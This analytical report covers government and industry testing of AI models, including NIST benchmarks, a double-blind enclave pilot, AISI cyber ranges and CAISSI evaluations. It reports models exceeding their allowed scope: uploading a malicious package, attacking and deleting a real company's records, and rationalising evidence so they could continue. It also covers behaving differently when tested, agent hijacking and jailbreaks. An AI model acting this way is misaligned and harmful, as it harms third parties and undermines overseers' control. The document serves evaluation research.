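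An advantage of AITE is that outside organizations can supply new tests. An airport or hospital that noticed a change, such as the spread of masks, could offer its own data, so NIST would not have to collect or simulate any. But in the early phases NIST will choose among the offers based on how useful each test would be and how easy it would be to add, and the queue for testing models has no provision for emergencies. NIST also plans to make the three existing tests harder as models improve, which will keep the scores informative but would not reveal that conditions in a laboratory or control room had changed.

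Using outside data also creates a risk that the face recognition benchmark largely avoided. A company that provided a dataset and also submitted a model would know the test questions in advance. NIST could address this by excluding the company's model from the results for that dataset.

### Tests without a definite answer

NIST's success in testing face recognition may be weak evidence that it can evaluate language models. Whether two photographs show the same person has a definite answer, and the government had millions of photographs labeled with names. It is much less clear how to score persuasiveness or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and the government has no comparable advantage in text. On this view, the government might do better to pay universities and companies to develop benchmarks, for instance through prizes.

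The objection does not apply to everything language models do. In NIST's *GenAI Test Code Pilot Evaluation Plan*, a language model reads a description of a program and writes code to test it. Anyone can check that code by running it on programs already known to be correct or faulty. Unlike in face recognition, a model's performance can depend on how the request is worded, so NIST requires every participant to use its fixed prompt and also to try prompts of their own, up to nine for each problem.

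Experts can check the answers to AITE's first tests, but those answers had to be established beforehand. For the genome test, NIST (2026) relied on a highly accurate, expert-confirmed assembly from several sequencing technologies. For the quantum dots, NIST (2026) used an algorithm to calculate the probability of each state, and four experts independently inspected every labeled diagram. People watched and labeled the public safety videos, which were scripted. Mistakes can still occur, as they did in the mugshot collection that NIST had to replace in 2019.

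A tester could also measure persuasiveness by asking people for their opinion before and after they talk to a model, or by counting how many donate to a charity. Each person's answer is definite, even though the average depends on who takes part and what they discuss. The test needs volunteers, as the Department of Homeland Security's mask trials did, so it would be slower and smaller than one run entirely on computers.

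The objection is strongest when the score depends on a judgment. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests whether models give harmful answers, and other AI models do the grading. MLCommons warns of "noise from use of automatic evaluation for subjective criteria". A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the grader misses 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones:

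| Model | Truly harmful answers | Answers flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 3.9% |
| B | 2% | 4.7% |

Model B gives twice as many harmful answers, but its measured rate is only about a fifth higher. Adding more questions would not help, since the grader would make the same kinds of mistakes on them. People could check a sample of the grader's decisions and correct for its errors, but only if they agreed on what counts as harmful.

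Dangerous knowledge falls in between. A chemistry question can have a single right answer, but an answer key can't show whether a model that knows it makes an attack more likely. In October 2026, the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the chemistry risks of AI models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). CAISSI is the NIST unit that tests advanced AI models, so the government was already working with a company on this benchmark, much as the objection recommends. AITE's data providers can likewise supply expertise that NIST lacks. I think the objection is now much weaker for tasks with checkable answers, though it still holds for harmful content, where people disagree about the answers themselves.

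### When the developer hosts the model

NIST could keep its photographs secret because developers sent their software to NIST. AITE seems to work the same way, since NIST promises to protect submitted models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive but unclassified material. This arrangement suits open models, which anyone can download. But companies usually keep their strongest models on their own servers and let customers send in questions. If NIST tested a model this way, the developer would receive every question in readable form. The first run would reveal the whole test, so a limit of one submission every four months would not keep it secret.

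The developer might then train its next model on the questions, deliberately or by accident. Suppose a model answers 60% of a test's questions correctly, and a fifth of the questions end up in its successor's training data. If the successor memorizes those and is otherwise no better, it will score 0.8 × 60% + 20% = 68%. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models.

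Testers can ask developers to promise not to store or use the questions. NIST relies on such promises in its GenAI challenges, whose rules forbid participants from examining the test data or training on it. Developers may well keep these promises, but outsiders can hardly check. A developer could instead give testers the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior. Companies rarely agree to this because the weights are expensive to produce and could be dangerous if misused. Some evaluators get direct access to weights for particular safety studies. As far as Trask and colleagues know, however, no outside evaluator has received an unencrypted copy of a leading model's weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

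### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The evaluator could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the questions, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026).

Both sides sent their material to a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the owner of the machine should not be able to read it. Each chip contains secret numbers from the factory, which it uses to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Changing the software changes the fingerprint. The procedure that Trask and colleagues describe works roughly as follows:

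1. One party rents and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privileges.
2. Each party asks for the signed fingerprint and checks that it matches the software they agreed on.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, both encrypted on the way.
4. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it. A party may black out trade secrets if the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
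5. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever party the two have chosen, or to both.

The nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tried this with AILuminate questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Its own staff judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test, using its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. In an earlier trial, in 2024, the AI company Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined, whose software coordinated all these tests, says Google could not see the models' answers either.

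The technical paper makes more cautious claims than the announcement. Gemini relies on some of Google's own code, and rewriting that code with open-source parts would have been too much work for the pilot. AVERI therefore could not have all the code inspected or checked against the approved list, but agreed to go ahead. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly to confirm its fingerprint, because the process requires private keys.

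The evaluators also had to trust Google more than the word "double-blind" suggests. An enclave is meant to protect its users from the company that owns the computer, assuming that company does not conspire with the chip makers. Here Google owned both the computer and the model, and its services helped sign and verify the fingerprint. An independent verifier or another company's cloud would strengthen the guarantee, though using another cloud would require Google to trust a competitor's computers with its weights.

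Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot tested the procedure but not whether secrecy changes the results. Testers could check this by writing a set of similar questions, dividing it at random, and running half in the enclave and half through the developer's ordinary servers. If later models improved much more on the half sent through the ordinary servers, leaked questions would be the likely reason.

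An enclave also doesn't guarantee that customers get the model the evaluator tested. The developer supplies the copy for testing, and its public service may use a newer version or add filters. Buyers of face recognition software faced the same problem. Publishing a fingerprint of the weights with the score would at least let an auditor compare the tested model with the one in public use.

Model size is another obstacle. The pilot ran on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such processors just to hold its weights, and Trask and colleagues have not yet extended the method to large groups of processors. Encryption slows the computation by less than 5%. The main bottleneck was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review. To respond quickly to a sudden change, testers would need to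 have contracts and approved code ready beforehand, as the laboratory contracts for coronavirus tests were when Omicron arrived.

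## Government testing of the most capable AI models

In 2020, the software stayed the same while the faces in front of the cameras changed. Developers of the most capable AI models, however, replace them every few months, and customers keep finding new uses for them. A government test can suddenly stop applying when a new model solves every task in it, when people let models act through software tools instead of only answering questions, or when the test environment differs from what the tester believed. All three happened in 2026. That year, the US government also reportedly told its testing unit to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do.

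### From unbeaten to beaten

Since 2023, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well AI models carry out cyberattacks. It first asked models questions in a chat window, then moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic, completed 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

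Each challenge tests one skill, but a real attack combines many, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks for a model to attack. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from the first look around the network to full control, and AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16.

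A test with many steps in a row can go from unbeaten to beaten very quickly. Suppose a model has the same chance of success at every step and gets no second try:

| Success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

On this simplified model, completing the attack in three of ten attempts corresponds to about 96.3% success per step. AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, which requires only about 98.4%. Counting only completed attacks would have shown no progress until April. AISI could see progress earlier because it also counted the steps completed in failed attempts.

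The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. AISI noted that such jumps do not always require a new release. A test result for "Mythos Preview" therefore means little unless the reader knows which version was tested, and the same is true of face recognition software.

AISI had warned in April that ranges without defenses would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models. The Last Ones range had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms.

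### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its hardest range, Zero Energy, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design.

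Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes a network of three separate Windows systems, for the corporate, management and research departments. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, signatures or encryption protect the internal traffic, and security software monitors the computers. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), stresses that the institute did not plant a way in. A model therefore had to find a weakness that the builders did not know about.

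The model starts on a computer with standard hacking tools and a network connection, but no login for the company's systems. AISI tells it to recover the hash (a scrambled form) of the password for the main administrator account in the research department, and gives it no hints.

Three models from the American company OpenAI took the test:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
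| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median cost per run, its 12 runs would have totaled roughly $2,000. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

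Every completed run succeeded, so the success rate can no longer rank the two Astra models and could not show that a future model is better. The two models still differ in time and cost. The 12 successes also do not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds. By the 3/N rule of thumb, its true failure rate could be as high as about 25%.

GPT-6 Astra's result of 11 out of 11 also excludes any run that did not finish. If AISI counted unfinished runs as failures, as NIST did with processing failures in face recognition, one such run would lower the rate to 11 out of 12, or 92%. That would hardly change the conclusion about what the model can do, but the difference could be large on a harder range, where more runs might not finish.

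### How long a new range lasts

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI launched the model, and published the result on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. NIST had taken 138 days to publish its first results on masks. AISI was faster because its range, Zero Energy, already existed when the model arrived. Models have now beaten Zero Energy, which took five months to build, so AISI needs another range to measure further progress.

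Models improve a lot in five months. AISI measures their progress by how long a human expert would need for the cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over five months, the older estimate implies growth by a factor of about 1.5, and the newer one by about 2.1. Models released since February have improved faster than both estimates. Builders who plan for the models available on their first day will therefore probably finish a range that is already too easy.

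### The router error

Zero Energy also had a fault. AISI intended the models to break into the network's outward-facing computers first and work inward from there. But a mistake in the router's settings let a model fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. It could then reach the protected internal services and the servers that control logins directly from its starting computer.

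The results are therefore weak evidence that the models could have broken through the outer layer, but they are good evidence about the inner services, which AISI had hardened and the models still had to defeat. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same opening and failed anyway, so the error probably does not explain why the newer models did better, though it may have made the Astra models' attacks faster and cheaper.

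AISI listed other reasons why a real network might be harder to attack than the simulated one. Nobody was watching the simulated network for intruders or responding to alarms. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' built-in protections, which did not work well there, and the computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. On the other hand, larger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could make the models more effective. The simulated network also had no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that many companies keep. Such systems often help attackers, so their absence may have made the test harder.

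Most organizations use cloud services to manage logins, but Zero Energy ran entirely on the fictional company's own computers. A hospital that relies on a cloud provider would need a different test.

The models also ran without their cyber safeguards, which are supposed to block requests for help with attacks in public use. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. The results show what the models can do, which matters if someone steals a model or gets around its safeguards. AISI said the results support OpenAI's judgment that both models reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

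### When a model acts instead of answering

In a chat test, the model produces text and a grader marks it. A model that controls tools, such as a web browser or a command line, is usually called an agent, and its output directly causes actions through those tools. A chat test may still accurately measure how well the model answers questions, but it cannot show what the model would do with access to an email account.

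During a routine cyber evaluation, AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, access to the internet. The model then took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet, which AISI disclosed on 4 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These actions went beyond the test, whereas only the testers would have seen a harmful answer in a chat window. On 1 October, AISI described security changes it had made to its evaluations and work that remained.

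Testers also need to record whether an agent solved each exercise by permitted means. Suppose model A solves 60 of 100 exercises without leaving the practice network. Model B solves 70, but in 15 of those it breaks into a computer that has nothing to do with the exercise. B solves ten more exercises in total but five fewer by permitted means, which a tester who records only whether the model found the answer would miss.

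AISI now runs separate tests for such behavior. In late September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software or services the victim relies on.

### A simulation connected to the internet

AISI knew that its model could reach the internet, but Anthropic wrongly assumed that its own models could not during a series of cybersecurity exercises. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained access to other organizations' real systems. The same outside company had built all the exercises. Each prompt included a statement that the model had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

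| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Entered outside accounts, then stopped when it realized they were real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

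The exercises were supposed to measure hacking skill inside a closed network. Fifteen systems installed the package from Mythos 5, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database. The incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. A failure in one of these runs would be weak evidence about the model's hacking skill, because it had spent part of its time attacking the wrong systems.

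Anthropic first described three of the incidents on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and at that point treated them mainly as operational failures. The models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic took this as a sign that they believed it.

In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw single pieces of the evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted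 the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Testers therefore cannot rely on a model's own account of where it thinks it is.

The incidents were also hard to find. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed others that also had internet access. The fourth incident, from January, turned up only in August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million needed a closer look, and found nothing else of similar severity. If the seven runs correspond to seven of those transcripts, a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have had about one chance in 7,000 of seeing at least one of the seven.

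Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal the problem because none combined mixed evidence about whether the setting was real with an exercise that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built such a test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The company is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Recent research finds that advanced models can often tell a test from real use and may behave differently when they do.

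METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the incidents. Anthropic's explanation changed within two months, so a second opinion would be useful.

### CAISSI's evaluations of Chinese models

The American counterpart of AISI is a unit of NIST. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 took its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Several of its best-known public reports are about Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The unit can run these models on its own machines, so their developers don't see the test questions.

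In September 2025, CAISI concluded that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. It had compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

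Some of the tests examined agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something an agent reads, such as an email, and the agent obeys it. One DeepSeek model was 12 times more likely to be hijacked than the American models, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*. In simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing messages, ran malware and stole data. In another test, the evaluators used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

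The 94% and 8% figures are easier to use than the ratio, because "twelve times more likely" could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. A company that lets an agent read its email would plan differently in each case.

The White House had called for this evaluation of foreign models in its AI plan, so CAISI was comparing foreign products with those of an industry its own government promotes. That is a reason to check the findings, and outsiders can repeat much of the work for models with public weights.

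The unit has also reacted quickly to new releases. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI evaluated it the same month, finding that it had been the most capable Chinese model at its release. In mid-2026, CAISI assessed another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, and found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open models, but CAISI noted that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards.

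In the summer of 2026, CAISI and AISI tested Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, together. They used ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University that gives a model a known software flaw and asks it to develop a working attack, as well as The Last Ones. Kimi K3 did worse on ExploitBench than the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The results on the 32-step range, reported by TechInformed, point the same way:

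| Model | Average steps completed, of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Leading American models | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was 11.5 steps behind the American models, or 36% of the range. The real gap is probably larger, because the later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge. NIST reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the evaluation. The American models are more capable, but their developers can block accounts and update safeguards, whereas nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded.

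### DualChem and a draft method for testing

CAISSI also agreed in February 2025 to develop tests with the company Scale AI, and the government chose chemistry as the first subject. The resulting test, DualChem, came out 20 months later and has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and methods for making them. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

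The questions are deliberately ambiguous. Earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, but a person planning an attack could ask about a procedure that also has legitimate uses. FedScoop reported that Scale tested about 30 leading models. They generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. On 600 questions, a score of 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 600), or about two percentage points. If all 30 models were equally good, the highest score would on average be about four points above 50% by luck, so most of the 17-point difference is real.

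The models' refusal behavior was more worrying than their accuracy. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found that they did not. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might have a dangerous use.

Scale also wants to measure uplift, meaning how much a model helps someone beyond what that person already knows. Suppose novices solve 10% of a set of problems alone, 30% with a search engine and 35% with a model. The uplift from the model is 25 percentage points compared with no help, but only five compared with the search engine. Testers can't calculate either figure from the model's accuracy alone, so they need people to attempt the problems with and without the model.

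Scale did not make the data public. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the company could build similar tests in other fields. Twenty months is a long time for one subject, though later tests might go faster with the agreement and working methods in place.

NIST has also proposed a method for organizations to design their own tests. On 7 August, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a draft, NIST AI 200-2, that sets out four stages. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organization starts from its own goals and puts the AI system through a series of "events", which produce data on whatever the organization wants to measure. NIST asked for comments until 6 October, including from people who read evaluation reports, such as purchasing specialists.

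The draft resembles Ngan and colleagues' 2020 advice to face recognition customers to measure accuracy on images from their own site. A bank can reasonably test a customer service agent this way. But it cannot build a cyber range or safely test for chemical weapons knowledge, so it depends on results from others for the most dangerous capabilities.

### The halt to public reports

On 10 June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* story in which several unnamed people said the administration had told CAISSI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. The joint evaluation of Kimi K3 appeared after that date, so the halt does not seem to have covered everything. If the exceptions are mostly foreign models, CAISSI will inform the public about the weaknesses of Chinese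 products but not American ones.

By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November. The unit's director had left within days of his appointment in April, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since served as acting director. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

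Also in August, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not published the text as of 10 September, CBS News reported. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for related documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In September, President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration has not said how it will monitor them.

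In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the White House to take a more comprehensive approach. They addressed their letter to the director of national intelligence and the head of the White House science office, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) reports that they wanted federal safety standards and independent testing, including tests of whether models can escape from closed environments.

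According to the November story, two former officials who did not want to be named also said that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, so the purpose of the arrangement is unclear. Critics fear that officials could alter or soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the unit more of the influence and money that it needs.

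### Secrecy and publication

The national security case for secrecy is that a detailed capability report helps attackers as well as defenders. A criminal group can learn from AISI's Zero Energy results which model can break into a hardened network and roughly what an attempt costs. The Kimi K3 report identifies a model that anyone can download and whose safeguards do not block such work. A government may also want to use its findings to protect its own networks before foreign intelligence services learn what it found. Companies might be more willing to hand over unreleased models if they knew the government would keep embarrassing results private.

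These reasons are strongest for attack methods and unrepaired weaknesses, and weaker for overall results. Criminals can test a public model themselves, but a hospital or water company probably has no one who can. The NCSC used the Zero Energy results to urge organizations to reassess their risks, and its advice would have been less convincing without the figures.

Critics of secrecy also object that it would leave companies to judge their own products. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still depend entirely on tests by the companies or by evaluators they choose. The Associated Press compared this with car safety, where the government crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public.

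NIST's face recognition benchmark shows that a tester can keep the test material secret and still publish the results. AISI's report on Zero Energy is more relevant here because the test involved real attack skills. AISI still published the success rates, costs and conditions, along with the router error. It seems possible to publish that much about most models while withholding attack details, though an exceptionally dangerous capability might justify more secrecy.

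### What outsiders can no longer check

Without regular reports, outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI has tested a particular American model, how the model did, or whether the tested version is the one customers use. They also cannot compare a company's claims with the government's findings, which the Federal Trade Commission was able to do in its case against IntelliVision.

Outsiders cannot find errors in unpublished tests either. If a CAISI test had a fault like the one in AISI's router, readers could not ask how it affected the result. They also would not know whether every leading model had already solved the test, so that it could no longer be used to measure progress. If the White House changed a finding, outsiders would have no original to compare it with.

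While the text of the August framework remains secret, outsiders cannot judge whether companies are following it. A company could truthfully say it had complied after passing an easy test or negotiating an exception.

Researchers can still download Kimi K3 or a DeepSeek model and repeat many of CAISI's tests. For an American model that runs only on its developer's servers, the public has the developer's own reports, tests by outside groups with whatever access the developer allows, and the results that Britain's AISI publishes.
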